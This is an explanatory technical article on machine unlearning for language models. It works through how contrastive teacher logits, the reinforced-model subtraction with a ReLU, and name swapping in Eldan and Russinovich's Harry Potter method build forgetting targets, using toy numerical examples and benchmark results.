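# Contrastive teacher logits: building forgetting targets for language models by comparing two predictions

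## Forgetting targets and the difference between two predictions

Machine unlearning tries to remove the influence of particular training text from a trained model. The text may be a copyrighted novel, someone's private details, or laboratory instructions that a developer doesn't want the model to have. One unlearning method uses contrastive teacher logits. For each position in the unwanted text, it estimates what a model that had never been trained on the text would have predicted, then trains the existing model to predict the same. Since no such model exists, the estimate comes from comparing two available predictions, such as those of a model before and after extra training on the text, or those of one model under two different prompts.

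### Logits, softmax and the model that never saw the text

A language model reads a stretch of text and predicts how it continues, one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. For every token in its vocabulary, which usually runs to tens of thousands, the network computes a raw score called a logit. A logit can be any number, positive or negative. The softmax function turns the whole list into probabilities:

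$$P(i) = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Here $z_i$ is the logit of token $i$, and the sum runs over the vocabulary. Adding the same constant to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, because the extra factor cancels between the numerator and denominator. The probabilities add up to one, so lowering one token's probability raises the total probability of the others. Ordinary training raises the probability of the token that actually came next by reducing the loss $-\log P(\text{next token})$, which is large when the model gives that token a low probability.

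Unlearning splits the training data into a forget set, the text whose influence must be removed, and a retain set, the text whose knowledge must be kept. The clean solution is to train a new model from scratch on the retain set alone. This retrained model is the standard for true ignorance of the forget set because it was never trained on it, but retraining a large model takes far too much computation. In *Who's Harry Potter?*, Eldan and Russinovich (2023) tried to make Llama2-7b, a fairly small model from Meta, forget the Harry Potter novels. Their procedure took about one GPU-hour (an hour of work by one graphics processor), while Meta had spent more than 184,000 GPU-hours training the model.

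Benchmarks avoid the cost by using invented material. For TOFU, a set of questions and answers about fictitious authors, researchers gave one model a short period of further training, called fine-tuning, on the whole set and fine-tuned another on nine tenths of it. The second model doesn't know the missing tenth, and the benchmark scores an unlearning method by how closely it reproduces that ignorance.

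When no retrained model exists, a teacher can stand in for it through teacher-student training, also called distillation. At each position, the teacher supplies a forgetting target, which may be a single token or a probability for every token in the vocabulary. Training adjusts the weights of the student, here the model that has to forget, until its predictions match the target. When the target is a full distribution, the trainer also has to choose how to measure the gap, usually with either forward KL, which weights errors by the teacher's probabilities, or reverse KL, which weights them by the student's. The teacher can be a single network or a formula that combines the outputs of several networks.

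### Why a penalty is not enough

Gradient ascent runs training backwards by increasing the loss on the forget set, which penalizes the model for every token of the unwanted text it predicts well. If this were enough, there would be no need to build forgetting targets, but Eldan and Russinovich rejected the idea using two example sentences.

In the first, Harry Potter walks up to someone and says, "Hello. My name is ___". A model can predict "Harry" without any knowledge of the novels, because the speaker's name appears a few words earlier and the model knows enough English to see that it follows "my name is". Penalizing the prediction still penalizes that knowledge of English. Most tokens in a novel are similarly predictable from grammar and context, so a penalty spread evenly over the text mostly suppresses general language ability instead of knowledge of the novel. *Rethinking LLM Unlearning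 Objectives* (2025) tracked the effects of gradient ascent step by step and found that the harm to untargeted data mirrored the forgetting of targeted data in both scale and trend.

The second sentence is "Harry Potter's two best friends are ___". Llama2-7b split almost all the probability between "Ron" and "Hermione". Suppose, with made-up figures, that the probabilities are 0.60 for "Ron", 0.38 for "Hermione" and 0.02 for everything else, and that the penalty subtracts 2 from the logit of "Ron". This multiplies the weight of "Ron" by $e^{-2}$, about 0.135, and renormalising gives 0.17 for "Ron", 0.79 for "Hermione" and 0.04 for everything else. The most likely answer is now "Hermione", which is also correct, so the penalty has not removed the model's knowledge of the novels.

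The calculus behind this is short. If $y$ is the penalised token, then

$$\frac{\partial \log P(y)}{\partial z_y} = 1 - P(y), \qquad \frac{\partial \log P(y)}{\partial z_j} = -P(j) \ \text{ for any other token } j.$$

A gradient-ascent step on the logits therefore lowers $z_y$ in proportion to $1 - P(y)$ and raises every other logit in proportion to that token's current probability. While the probability of "Ron" is close to 1, the step is tiny, which explains Eldan and Russinovich's complaint that the method needs a very large number of steps. As that probability falls toward zero, the step grows toward its maximum size and stays near it. The logit of "Hermione", the most likely alternative, rises the most.

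Later work has confirmed both problems, that nothing stops gradient ascent and that it can raise the probability of the wrong tokens. *Negative Preference Optimization* (2024) uses the term "catastrophic collapse" for what happens when gradient ascent runs on its own. The model's general usefulness quickly drops to zero, and the quality of the forgetting improves only briefly before it falls too. The paper attributes this to the fact that the push on a token does not shrink once the token is forgotten. *Unlearners Can Lie* (2026) adds that the loss grows without limit as the token's probability nears zero, and that the model can keep raising it by either lowering the token's logit or raising the logits of other tokens. In the experiments of *Crossing the Margin Cliff* (2026), the loss on retained text exploded within tens of steps, the utility score ended at 0.000 and the output degenerated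 into noise.

*Negative Preference Optimization* uses a gentler penalty that pushes the model away from the text more slowly. This reduces the collapse but does not solve the problem in the Hermione example. *LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs* (2025) tracked where the probability went under each kind of penalty. Under gradient ascent, it first moved into outputs that were already likely, and then the model collapsed. Under the gentler penalty, it stayed in those likely outputs, which were mostly paraphrases of the answer the model was supposed to forget, and the model's replies remained much closer in meaning to the original than a retrained model's replies. The paper borrows the term "squeezing effect" for this. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) analyses the effect theoretically. It finds that when a model already concentrates its probability on one output, penalizing an unlikely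 output can move probability from nearly all the alternatives to the one the model already favours.

Eldan and Russinovich acknowledge that earlier work had shown penalties to be effective in certain privacy settings, and gradient ascent does not have to collapse if it is stopped in time. In *Divergence Decoding*, Merchant and Levy (2026) searched over learning rates and training lengths on TOFU and found a setting that kept utility at 0.87, compared with 1.00 for the original model. The tuned model scored 0.51 on memorisation, close to the retrained model's 0.53, but only 0.61 on privacy, compared with 0.98. The privacy score falls when a model forgets too much as well as when it forgets too little. Overall, the tuned model scored 0.63 and the retrained model 0.78. A carefully tuned penalty can therefore stop a model from reciting the data it should forget, but the result still differs from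 a model that never trained on that data.

*H2DF* (2026), a newer proposal, limits the penalty itself. It measures how surprising comparable text is to the model when it was not trained on that text, and uses that range as the target for the forget set. The penalty fades once a passage is surprising enough, and an optional second term pulls the passage back if it overshoots. This prevents the runaway loss, but it sets only how unlikely the old text should be and leaves open what the model should predict instead, which was the original problem with "Ron" and "Hermione".

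Eldan and Russinovich wanted to know, for every token in the text, which token a model that had not been trained on the novels would have predicted. They call this the generic prediction. For "my name is", the generic prediction is still "Harry", so nothing needs to change. For the two best friends, it is a plausible continuation other than either friend's name. Training with this target has a natural end point, because the student stops changing once it agrees with the teacher.

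### Adding a difference of logits

The remaining difficulty is to compute the prediction of a model nobody has. Suppose two models, $a$ and $b$, differ mainly in how much they know of the forget set, with $b$ the better informed. Neither has to be good enough to serve as the teacher. What the method takes from them is the difference, token by token, which it then applies to the model that has to forget. Writing $z$ for that model's logits,

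$$\hat z = z + \alpha\,(z_a - z_b)$$

The logit offset is the difference scaled by $\alpha$, the suppression strength. Eldan and Russinovich used the model itself as $a$ and a copy trained further on the novels as $b$. Others have used a pair of small models, or one model prompted as a novice and then as an expert.

Softmax turns this addition into a multiplication. By the softmax formula, a logit equals the logarithm of the token's probability plus a constant, $z_i = \log P(i) + C$, where $C$ depends on the preceding text but is the same for every token. Merchant and Levy substitute this for each of the three models and collect the constants:

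$$\log \hat P(i) = \log P(i) + \alpha\,[\log P_a(i) - \log P_b(i)] + \text{constant}$$

Exponentiating both sides gives

$$\hat P(i) \propto P(i)\left(\frac{P_a(i)}{P_b(i)}\right)^{\alpha}$$

and dividing by the total makes the probabilities add up to one again. Where $a$ and $b$ agree about a token, the ratio is 1 and the token keeps its weight. Where $b$ thinks it likelier, the weight shrinks, and where $a$ does, it grows.

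A vocabulary of three tokens is enough to see it work. After "Harry went back to class, where he saw", let the probabilities be:

| Token | Model to be changed, $P$ | Less informed, $P_a$ | Better informed, $P_b$ | Ratio $P_a/P_b$ | Product at $\alpha = 1$ | Renormalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ron | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 1/4 | 0.125 | 0.20 |
| Hermione | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 1/4 | 0.100 | 0.16 |
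| his | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 4 | 0.400 | 0.64 |

The products add up to 0.625, and dividing each by that sum gives the last column. Adding offsets to the logits gives the same result. The offset is $\log \tfrac14$, or −1.39, for both names and +1.39 for "his". For "Ron", adding the offset to $\log 0.50 = -0.69$ gives −2.08, and $e^{-2.08}$ is 0.125, the same as its product.

Both names become less likely, because the better-informed model gives both a higher probability than the other model does, and their odds against each other stay at five to four. The penalty above, by contrast, could lower "Ron" only by raising "Hermione". The suppression strength $\alpha$ acts as an exponent, so the probabilities change quickly as it grows. At $\alpha = 0.5$, the names have probabilities of 0.38 and 0.31, and "his" has 0.31. At $\alpha = 2$, "his" has 0.97.

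At $\alpha = 1$, the result would be exactly right if $P_a/P_b$ equaled the ratio of the retrained model's probability to the current model's for every token. The identity does not guarantee this. In practice the two ratios are only similar, and how similar depends on the choice of $a$ and $b$.

### The same arithmetic before October 2023

Multiplying distributions predates modern language models. Hinton (2002), in *Training Products of Experts by Minimizing Contrastive Divergence*, proposed combining several models, called experts, by multiplying their probabilities and renormalising, instead of averaging them as was usual. A product of vague models can be sharp, unlike their average, because an outcome remains likely only if every expert gives it a reasonable probability. In his example for language, one expert checks that tenses agree and another that subject and verb agree in number.

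*DExperts* (Liu, Sap and colleagues, 2021) added the division. It steered GPT-2 away from toxic language with two fine-tuned copies, an expert trained on harmless comments and an anti-expert trained on toxic ones, using the formula above with $\alpha = 2$. The chance of at least one toxic continuation in 25 attempts fell from 0.520 to 0.128. The paper also tested the anti-expert alone, with the base model serving as the expert. The formula then reduces to $(1+\alpha)z - \alpha z^-$, where $z^-$ is the anti-expert's logits. This equals $z - \alpha(z^- - z)$, the subtraction that Eldan and Russinovich started from two years later. This version lowered the chance of a toxic continuation only to 0.191. It also raised perplexity, a measure of how improbable the text is under a larger model, from 25 to 52, compared with about 32 for the full version.

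*Contrastive Decoding* (Li, Holtzman and colleagues, 2022) compares a large model, OPT-13B, with a small one, OPT-125M, and chooses text whose probability is highest under the large model relative to the small one. The reasoning is that small models are even more prone to dull and repetitive text than large ones. The paper also shows that this ratio can be misleading when both probabilities are tiny. In one example, the absurd token "NetMessage" had a probability of $3 \times 10^{-9}$ under the large model and $8 \times 10^{-14}$ under the small one, a ratio of about 37,500, so it scored higher than every sensible candidate. Li and colleagues therefore admit only tokens with at least a tenth of the probability of the large model's first choice. Multiplying by a base probability, as the identity does, gives some protection, but this protection weakens as $\alpha$ grows. With the large model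 as the base, "NetMessage" has a weight of about 0.0001 at $\alpha = 1$ and about 4 at $\alpha = 2$, which is more than any token on which the two models agree can have.

Classifier-free guidance did away with the second model. Sanchez, Fan and colleagues (2023), in *Stay on topic with Classifier-Free Guidance*, carried the technique over from image generation and contrasted one model's predictions with the prompt and without it:

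$$\log \hat P(w \mid c) = \log P(w) + \gamma\,[\log P(w \mid c) - \log P(w)]$$

Here $c$ is the prompt, $w$ is the next token, and the text generated so far is left out of the notation. Setting $\gamma = 1$ gives ordinary prompting, and higher values exaggerate the prompt's effect. By Bayes' rule, the ratio $P(w \mid c)/P(w)$ is proportional to $P(c \mid w)$, the probability that a text belongs with that prompt. Earlier methods trained a separate classifier to estimate this probability, but here it comes from the language model itself. With $\gamma = 1.5$, the smallest LLaMA model improved from 73.6 to 81.3 percent on LAMBADA, a word-prediction test, using nearly twice the computation. The user can also add a "negative prompt" to the unprompted prediction $P(w)$, which pushes the output away from whatever that prompt describes. *Erasing Conceptual Knowledge from Language Models* (Gandikota,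 Feucht and colleagues, 2024) cites this line of work as the inspiration for its expert and novice prompts.

These decoding methods change a model's predictions during generation but not its weights, so anyone who has the weights can recover the old predictions by omitting the offset. For unlearning, the combined distribution has to serve as a teacher, so that training puts the change into the student's weights.

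## October 2023: subtracting the logits of a model trained further on the text

Eldan and Russinovich had no good way to train a model to forget the Harry Potter novels, but they could easily train it further on them. So they trained a copy further on the novels, compared its predictions with the original's, and shifted the original's predictions away from the copy's.

### The reinforced model

They started from Llama2-7b-chat, which Meta tuned for conversation, and trained it further on 3.1 million tokens. About 2.1 million came from the novels, and the other million were synthetic discussions, blog posts and encyclopedia-style entries about the books. They split the text into blocks of 512 tokens and trained for three epochs, or passes through the text, at a learning rate of $3 \times 10^{-6}$. Each weight update used 128 blocks, which gives about 47 updates per epoch and 140 in all. They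 call the result the reinforced model.

The extra training raises the logits of "Ron" and "Hermione" in sentences where the original model, the baseline, already favours them. It also makes the reinforced model produce content from the novels with almost no prompting. The model completes "His best friends were" with Ron and Hermione, and "The scar on his" with "forehead", though neither prompt mentions the books. Eldan and Russinovich consider this second effect more important for their purposes. It lets them identify tokens tied to the novels by comparing the two models' logits, even in sentences with no obvious clue.

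### Subtracting the increase

The first version of the formula takes each logit's increase from baseline to reinforced model, multiplies it by the suppression strength, and subtracts it from the baseline logit:

$$v_{\text{generic}} = v_{\text{baseline}} - \alpha\,(v_{\text{reinforced}} - v_{\text{baseline}})$$

The token with the highest entry in $v_{\text{generic}}$ is the generic prediction.

A toy example makes the arithmetic visible. Eldan and Russinovich use the sentence "Harry Potter went back to class where he saw ___". Suppose the vocabulary has only four tokens, and give them these invented logits, with $\alpha = 5$, the value the paper uses:

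| Token | Baseline | Reinforced | Change | Plain formula | ReLU formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ron | 10 | 11 | +1 | 5 | 5 |
| Hermione | 9 | 10.5 | +1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| the | 6 | 5.5 | −0.5 | 8.5 | 6 |
| his | 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |

For "Ron" the plain formula gives $10 - 5 \times 1 = 5$, and for "the" it gives $6 - 5 \times (-0.5) = 8.5$. Softmax turns the columns into probabilities:

| Token | Baseline | Reinforced | Plain formula | ReLU formula |
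|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ron | 0.72 | 0.62 | 0.03 | 0.21 |
| Hermione | 0.26 | 0.38 | 0.001 | 0.01 |
| the | 0.013 | 0.003 | 0.94 | 0.57 |
| his | 0.005 | 0.002 | 0.03 | 0.21 |

The plain formula suppresses both names. It also raises the probability of "the" from about 1 percent to 94 percent, and part of that rise is unrelated to suppressing the names. The logit of "the" fell by 0.5 during the extra training, and the formula subtracts five times that change, which adds 2.5 to the logit.

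Some of this is reasonable. If training on the novels makes "the" less likely after "he saw", a model without that training would presumably give it a higher probability. But a token's logit can also fall for reasons that have little to do with the novels, and the formula multiplies every fall by five. If the example had a fifth token, "tax", with a baseline logit of 1 and a reinforced logit of −1, the baseline would give it a probability of roughly one in eleven thousand. The plain formula would give it a logit of $1 + 5 \times 2 = 11$, higher than any other token's, and a probability of 0.92. Llama 2 has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, and one such token is enough to spoil the prediction at a position.

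The second version of the formula avoids this with a ReLU, a function that leaves positive numbers alone and replaces negative ones with zero:

$$v_{\text{generic}} = v_{\text{baseline}} - \alpha\,\text{ReLU}(v_{\text{reinforced}} - v_{\text{baseline}})$$

Now a logit that fell keeps its baseline value. "The" stays at 6, and "tax" stays at 1 with a probability of 0.004. No token can score higher than it did in the baseline, so a token can become the top prediction only because the ones above it dropped. Eldan and Russinovich want information only from the logits that increased, and say that this version "seems to yield better results", but they give no figures for the comparison. Wang, Zi and colleagues (2025) adopted the same formula in *Balancing Forget Quality and Model Utility*, where they call the reinforced model the "augmented model". They treat tokens whose logits consistently rise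 as influenced by the forget set, and leave the rest unchanged to protect the model's other knowledge.

The ReLU version needs a larger multiplier to reach the same answer. In the four-token example, the plain formula lowers "Ron" and raises "the", so "the" ranks first once $\alpha$ passes 2.7. With the ReLU, "the" stays at 6 and "Ron" has to fall from 10 to below 6, which takes an $\alpha$ above 4. The two formulas therefore choose different tokens when $\alpha$ is between 2.7 and 4. A reinforced model that has had only 140 updates may not differ much from its baseline, which is one likely reason for setting $\alpha$ as high as 5.

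### Where the ReLU has its zero

Eldan and Russinovich describe their method in terms of probabilities, but their formula compares logits. In the paper, they say to look for tokens whose probabilities did not increase. In a shorter account on Microsoft's website, they say that they check which tokens' probabilities rose significantly and treat those as related to the content. In the toy example, the logit of "Ron" rises by 1, so the formula suppresses it. But its probability drops from 0.72 to 0.62, because the logit of "Hermione" rises by more, so the verbal rule would count "Ron" among the generic tokens.

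The two can disagree because adding a constant to every logit leaves the softmax output unchanged but can change the ReLU output. Adding 1 to all the reinforced logits makes them 12, 11.5, 6.5 and 6, and the differences from the baseline become 2, 2.5, 0.5 and 1. None is negative, so the ReLU has no effect and the result matches the plain formula's. The probability of "the" rises from 0.57 to 0.94, although neither model's predictions have changed.

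Lowering the reinforced logits does more harm. This table shows what the ReLU formula produces after the addition of one constant to all four of them:

| Constant added | Ron | Hermione | the | his | Top token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | 0.03 | 0.001 | 0.94 | 0.03 | the |
| 0 | 0.21 | 0.01 | 0.57 | 0.21 | the |
| −0.5 | 0.75 | 0.02 | 0.17 | 0.06 | Ron |
| −1.5 | 0.72 | 0.26 | 0.013 | 0.005 | Ron |

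At +0.5 or higher, the formula is the plain one, and at −1.5 or lower, it subtracts nothing and returns the baseline. Between those values, the top token changes from "the" back to "Ron" at −0.2.

The algebra shows where the constant enters. A logit is the logarithm of a probability plus a constant, so write $\Delta$ for the reinforced model's constant minus the baseline's. The ReLU formula then amounts to

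$$\hat P(i) \propto P_{\text{base}}(i)\,\min\!\left(1,\; e^{-\Delta}\,\frac{P_{\text{base}}(i)}{P_{\text{reinf}}(i)}\right)^{\alpha}$$

In the plain formula, the factor $e^{-\Delta}$ cancels. Here it is inside the minimum and sets the threshold at which suppression begins. In the toy example, $\Delta$ is 1.15 and $e^{-\Delta}$ is 0.32, so a token avoids suppression only if the extra training cut its probability to less than about a third of its earlier value. The probability of "Ron" fell only to 86 percent of its earlier value, so the formula still suppresses it. If $\Delta$ were zero, the formula would match the verbal rule.

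This follows from arithmetic on the formula, not from an experiment. Eldan and Russinovich don't discuss the constant when they introduce the ReLU, and Wang and colleagues also apply the ReLU to raw logits. The same principle appears in *Softmax Reparameterization for Output-Head Quantization* (2026), in which Kadav, Flores and colleagues aimed to compress the last layer of small language models. That layer stores one row of weights per token and multiplies it by the network's internal state to get the token's logit. They subtracted the same vector from every row, which shifts all the logits together and left the full-precision predictions unchanged. On Phi-4-mini, the vector that worked best was four times the average row. They also point out that some models apply another function to each logit before softmax, and that the shift must be added back before that function or the predictions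 will change. A ReLU on the difference between two sets of logits raises the same problem.

It is harder to say how large the constant is in practice. It may well be small, because the reinforced model begins as an exact copy of the baseline, so $\Delta$ starts at zero, and 140 updates may not move it far. Ordinary training also pushes the correct token's logit up by as much as it pushes the other logits down in total. But it does this by changing weights that all positions share, which can still shift all the logits together. Such a shift doesn't change the loss, so training doesn't correct it.

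Over a full pretraining run, such shifts can become a problem. *Output Embedding Centering for Stable LLM Pretraining* (2026) shows that the average logit is proportional to the average of the rows in the last layer, and proposes keeping the average row at zero to stop the logits from growing. *The Role of Quantization in Loss Spikes* (2026) describes the same remedy and an older one, a penalty called z-loss that discourages logits from drifting far from zero. Both papers study the stability of pretraining, so they offer little evidence about a short fine-tune. Nobody appears to have published the size of the shift between a baseline and its reinforced copy.

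An obvious fix is to remove the constant by shifting each set of logits to average zero before comparing them. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) did this for a different purpose, to compare a network's logits before and after switching off parts of it. In the toy example, this shift corresponds to the −0.5 row of the table, and the top token becomes "Ron". Comparing the logarithms of the probabilities instead, which makes $\Delta$ zero, also gives "Ron", this time with 0.92. Both versions fail here, while the raw version works. Four tokens are a poor guide to a real vocabulary, where an average over 32,000 logits would mostly reflect tokens with no chance of being chosen. But the example shows that the choice of zero point can change the answer, so anyone who reimplements the method has to make that choice deliberately.

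### The combined algorithm

The teacher combines the reinforced model with name swapping. Eldan and Russinovich used GPT-4 to compile a dictionary of about 1,500 anchor terms with generic translations. To stop characters from changing names mid-passage, they left repeated anchor terms out of the loss and lowered the logits of translations that had already appeared.

Algorithm 1 in the paper puts the two halves together, working through the forget set one block at a time:

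1. Replace each anchor term in the block with its translation, so that "Harry" becomes "Jon" and "Hogwarts" becomes "Mystic Academy". Record which position in the new text corresponds to each position in the old one, since a translation can have more or fewer tokens than the original.
2. Run the baseline model on the name-swapped text and collect its logits at the matching positions.
3. Run the reinforced model on the original text.
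4. Subtract the logits of step 2 from those of step 3, replace negative results with zero, and multiply by $\alpha$.
5. Subtract the result from the logits of step 2.

With $x$ for the original text and $x'$ for the name-swapped text, the whole procedure is

$$v_{\text{generic}} = v_{\text{baseline}}(x') - \alpha\,\text{ReLU}\big(v_{\text{reinforced}}(x) - v_{\text{baseline}}(x')\big)$$

This differs from the earlier formula in a way that is easy to miss. The two models no longer read the same text, so the difference between them has two sources:

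$$v_{\text{reinforced}}(x) - v_{\text{baseline}}(x') = \underbrace{v_{\text{reinforced}}(x) - v_{\text{baseline}}(x)}_{\text{extra training}} + \underbrace{v_{\text{baseline}}(x) - v_{\text{baseline}}(x')}_{\text{name swap}}$$

The first part compares the predictions of two models, and the reinforced model was built for this comparison. The second part compares one model's predictions on two texts.

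To continue the toy example, suppose that on "Jon Smith went back to class where he saw" the baseline's logits are 6 for "Ron", 5 for "Hermione", 8 for "the" and 7 for "his". The offset then breaks down as follows:

| Token | From extra training | From name swap | Total | Final logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ron | +1 | +4 | +5 | −19 |
| Hermione | +1.5 | +4 | +5.5 | −22.5 |
| the | −0.5 | −2 | −2.5 | 8 |
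| his | 0 | −2 | −2 | 7 |

Most of the offset comes from the name swap, and the same multiplier applies to both parts. The two names end up with practically no probability, while "the" gets 0.73 and "his" 0.27. The baseline already favoured these two tokens on the swapped text before the subtraction. Where the swap alone already puts a harmless token first, the subtraction can't change which token comes first, because it can only lower logits and the ReLU term is zero for that token.

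Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Who's Harry Potter*, describe the 2023 method as name swapping alone. The teacher in their description is the original model's prediction on the text with the names replaced, which is the formula at $\alpha = 0$. This leaves out the reinforced model, but it is a fair description of the positions where only the name swap changes the target.

The subtraction matters when a passage still resembles the novels after its names are swapped. In one of the paper's examples, the text reads "They directed their wands" and the forgetting target for "wands" is "gaze". With the names changed, the passage is still about young wizards, so the baseline could easily go on predicting "wands". Suppose it gives "wands" a logit of 9 and "gaze" a logit of 7, and the reinforced model, reading the original, gives 10 and 6. Then "wands" drops to $9 - 5 \times 1 = 4$,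 while "gaze" stays at 7 and becomes the target. The paper doesn't identify which part of the procedure produced the target in its example.

Combining the name swap with the reinforced model also has drawbacks. Given the sentence "Harry went up to him and said, 'Hi, my name is ___'", both the baseline and reinforced models predict "Harry", so extra training adds little to its logit and the reinforced model alone would leave it mostly untouched. In the combined algorithm, the baseline model is given a version about Jon and assigns "Harry" a low logit, while the reinforced model is given the original and assigns it a high one, so the formula suppresses "Harry" heavily. This penalises the model for copying a name from earlier in the sentence, an ordinary skill that it did not learn from the novels. Leaving repeated anchor terms out of the loss prevents damage in cases like this.

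The ReLU matters more here than in the version without name swapping. "The" and "his" have higher logits on the swapped text than the reinforced model gives them on the original, so the formula without the ReLU would raise them to 20.5 and 17. It would also raise the logit of every other token that the new names happen to make more likely, by five times the difference.

The constant shift is also harder to dismiss. The argument that it stays small relied on the two models being nearly the same, but the average logit depends on the network's internal state as well as its weights, and changing the text changes that state. The baseline's average logit could therefore differ between "Harry went up to him" and "Jon went up to him" even without any training, and the ReLU's threshold would then vary from one position to the next.

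### Keeping only the top token

After the subtraction, Eldan and Russinovich keep only the token with the highest logit at each position. The student, which is the baseline model, reads the original text with its names unchanged and trains to predict these tokens as if they were the true continuation. In the paper's sample passage, the target is "her" where the book has "Ron", "Jack" where it has "Harry", and "the" where it has the first token of "Ravenclaw". Because the input still contains the names Hermione and Ron, the training pushes the model away from the novels' text in the places where a name would have prompted it to continue as the novels do.

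The student trains for two epochs at a learning rate of $10^{-6}$, a third of the rate used for the reinforced model. Eldan and Russinovich say that roughly 150 steps are enough. By the same count as before, two epochs are only about 95 steps, and they do not explain the difference.

When only the top token is kept, the teacher's confidence no longer affects the target. In the first toy example, the plain formula gave "the" a probability of 0.94 and the ReLU version gave it 0.57, but both now produce the same target. Once $\alpha$ is high enough to put "the" first, raising it further changes nothing at that position. Every position also counts equally, whether the teacher is almost certain or nearly undecided between two tokens.

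It also changes what the student learns. Training on a single token has its minimum loss only where the student gives "the" a probability of 1. Training on the full distribution would instead have its minimum where the student gives "the" 0.57 and leaves 0.21 for "his". The difference shows up in the first step. For either kind of target, the push on each logit is the target probability minus the student's current probability:

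| Token | Student now | Push, single token | Push, full distribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ron | 0.72 | −0.72 | −0.51 |
| Hermione | 0.26 | −0.26 | −0.26 |
| the | 0.013 | +0.99 | +0.56 |
| his | 0.005 | −0.005 | +0.21 |

Training on the single token lowers the probability of "Ron" more strongly than training on the full distribution, because it discards the 0.21 that the teacher still assigns to that name. That may suit someone who mainly wants to remove the name. But it also slightly lowers the probability of "his", a sensible continuation that the teacher rates forty times as likely as the student does, and that the full distribution would raise. The student gets one replacement for what it has to forget and no information about other plausible continuations.

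Two things limit the damage. The novels contain many similar sentences with different targets, such as "her" in one and "the" in another, and a student that can't memorise each one will spread its probability over several targets. The training is also short and the learning rate low, so the student stops training well before it becomes certain of any target.

Eldan and Russinovich don't explain why they kept only one token. Storage may have been one reason. A list of targets for 3.1 million tokens takes little space, but storing 32,000 logits for each token would require about 99 billion numbers, or 200 gigabytes at two bytes each. Computing the teacher's predictions during training would avoid the storage but require running both the baseline and the reinforced model alongside the student at every step. Liu and colleagues and Wang and colleagues both train the student on the teacher's whole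 distribution.

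## Which tokens the 2023 subtraction suppressed, and where it failed

Eldan and Russinovich reported the student's predictions after every 20 training steps, showing the order in which words from the novels disappeared. These predictions come from the full algorithm, which combines the subtraction with name swapping. When they tested each part alone, the subtraction did much worse than the name swapping.

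### The student's predictions during training

For the prompt "Harry Potter studies", the most likely next token changed from "magic" to "the":

| Token | Before | 20 steps | 60 steps | 100 steps | 120 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| magic | 0.224 | 0.219 | 0.178 | 0.016 | 0 |
| at | 0.167 | 0.159 | 0.158 | 0.153 | 0.094 |
| the | 0.086 | 0.166 | 0.203 | 0.442 | 0.574 |
| Div | 0.080 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
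| Def | 0.049 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| his | 0.038 | 0.021 | 0.020 | 0.011 | 0 |
| hard | 0.015 | 0.017 | 0.026 | 0 | 0 |
| law | 0 | 0 | 0.017 | 0.040 | 0.027 |

The tables probably keep only the most likely tokens and rescale their probabilities, so a zero means that a token was left out. Softmax never produces an exact zero, and in a similar table for another prompt, the original model has only two entries, which add up to exactly 1.

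"Div" and "Def" are presumably the first pieces of "Divination" and "Defence Against the Dark Arts", two school subjects in the novels. Both disappeared within 20 steps, while "magic" lost little in the first 60 steps and then collapsed. "Magic" may have lasted longer because the name-swapped text is still about magic. For example, the dictionary of anchor terms replaces "house-elves" with "magic servants".

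The rise of "the" is weaker evidence of forgetting than it looks, because the word can begin both remembered and generic continuations. Eldan and Russinovich's examples of each, "at the Hogwarts school" and "at the local elementary school", start with the same two words, and "the" could equally lead to "the Dark Arts". The student also lost "his" and "hard", although "studies hard" has nothing to do with the novels. That is consistent with training on a single target token per position.

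Another prompt ends with Harry going to see the headmaster, "looking forward to finally tell Professor ___". The original model split its probability between "D" (0.72), for Dumbledore, and "McG" (0.28), for McGonagall. After 20 steps, the most likely token was "S" at 0.25, which could begin "Snape". "Qu" and "Min" had also appeared at about 0.04 each, probably for Professor Quirrell and for McGonagall's first name, Minerva. For a while, some of the probability moved to other teachers at the same school, much as it does under gradient ascent. But by step 40, "D", "McG", "Qu" and "Min" had dropped off the list of most likely tokens and "S" had fallen to 0.05. By step 120, "N" and "F" each had about 0.15.

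Some remembered tokens kept part of their probability. For "he felt the scar on his", the original model gave "fore", the start of "forehead", a probability of 1.0000. After 120 steps, "fore" still had 0.19, and "hand" had the highest probability, 0.62. A forehead is an ordinary place for a scar, so a model that had never been trained on the novels might well give "fore" some probability too.

### Familiarity scores and benchmark costs

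Eldan and Russinovich measured forgetting with two familiarity scores. For the completion score, they gave GPT-4 random 300-word passages from the novels and had it write 300 prompts that someone who knew the books could complete. The tested model completed each prompt, and GPT-4 graded the result from 0 to 3. A 3 meant that the completion contained names or details unique to the books and absent from the prompt. A 2 meant that it contained typical themes, such as wizards, that nothing in the prompt suggested. A 1 meant a possible lucky guess. Only 2s and 3s counted toward the score, and a 3 counted five times as much as a 2.

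Lynch, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Eight Methods to Evaluate Robust Unlearning in LLMs*, describe the score as one point for each completion rated 3 and 0.2 for each rated 2, divided by the number of completions. By that formula, the original model's 0.290 is equivalent to 87 completions rated 3 out of 300, and the final student's 0.007 to about two. Thaker, Maurya and colleagues (2024), in *Guardrail Baselines for Unlearning in LLMs*, describe the scale as running from 0 to 5, which would make both scores smaller shares of the maximum. The score falls by 98 percent on either scale.

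The probability score needs no generated text. Eldan and Russinovich picked 30 prompts whose next token would reveal knowledge of the books, and sorted the plausible next tokens by hand into idiosyncratic and generic ones. The score is the total probability the model gives to the idiosyncratic tokens, averaged over the prompts. In the table below, the last row is the plain average of the seven general benchmarks they ran, which test science questions, reading and everyday reasoning:

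| Steps | 0 | 20 | 40 | 60 | 80 | 100 | 120 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiarity, completions | 0.290 | 0.040 | 0.020 | 0.017 | 0.007 | 0.007 | 0.007 |
| Familiarity, probabilities | 0.244 | 0.062 | 0.022 | 0.012 | 0.011 | 0.008 | 0.006 |
| Average of seven benchmarks | 0.619 | 0.619 | 0.614 | 0.611 | 0.609 | 0.607 | 0.605 |

The first 20 steps produced 88 percent of the fall in the completion score and left the benchmark average unchanged. The next 100 steps removed most of the remaining completion score and lowered the benchmark average by 1.4 points. The score on ARC-challenge, a set of hard science questions, fell the most, from 0.440 to 0.414.

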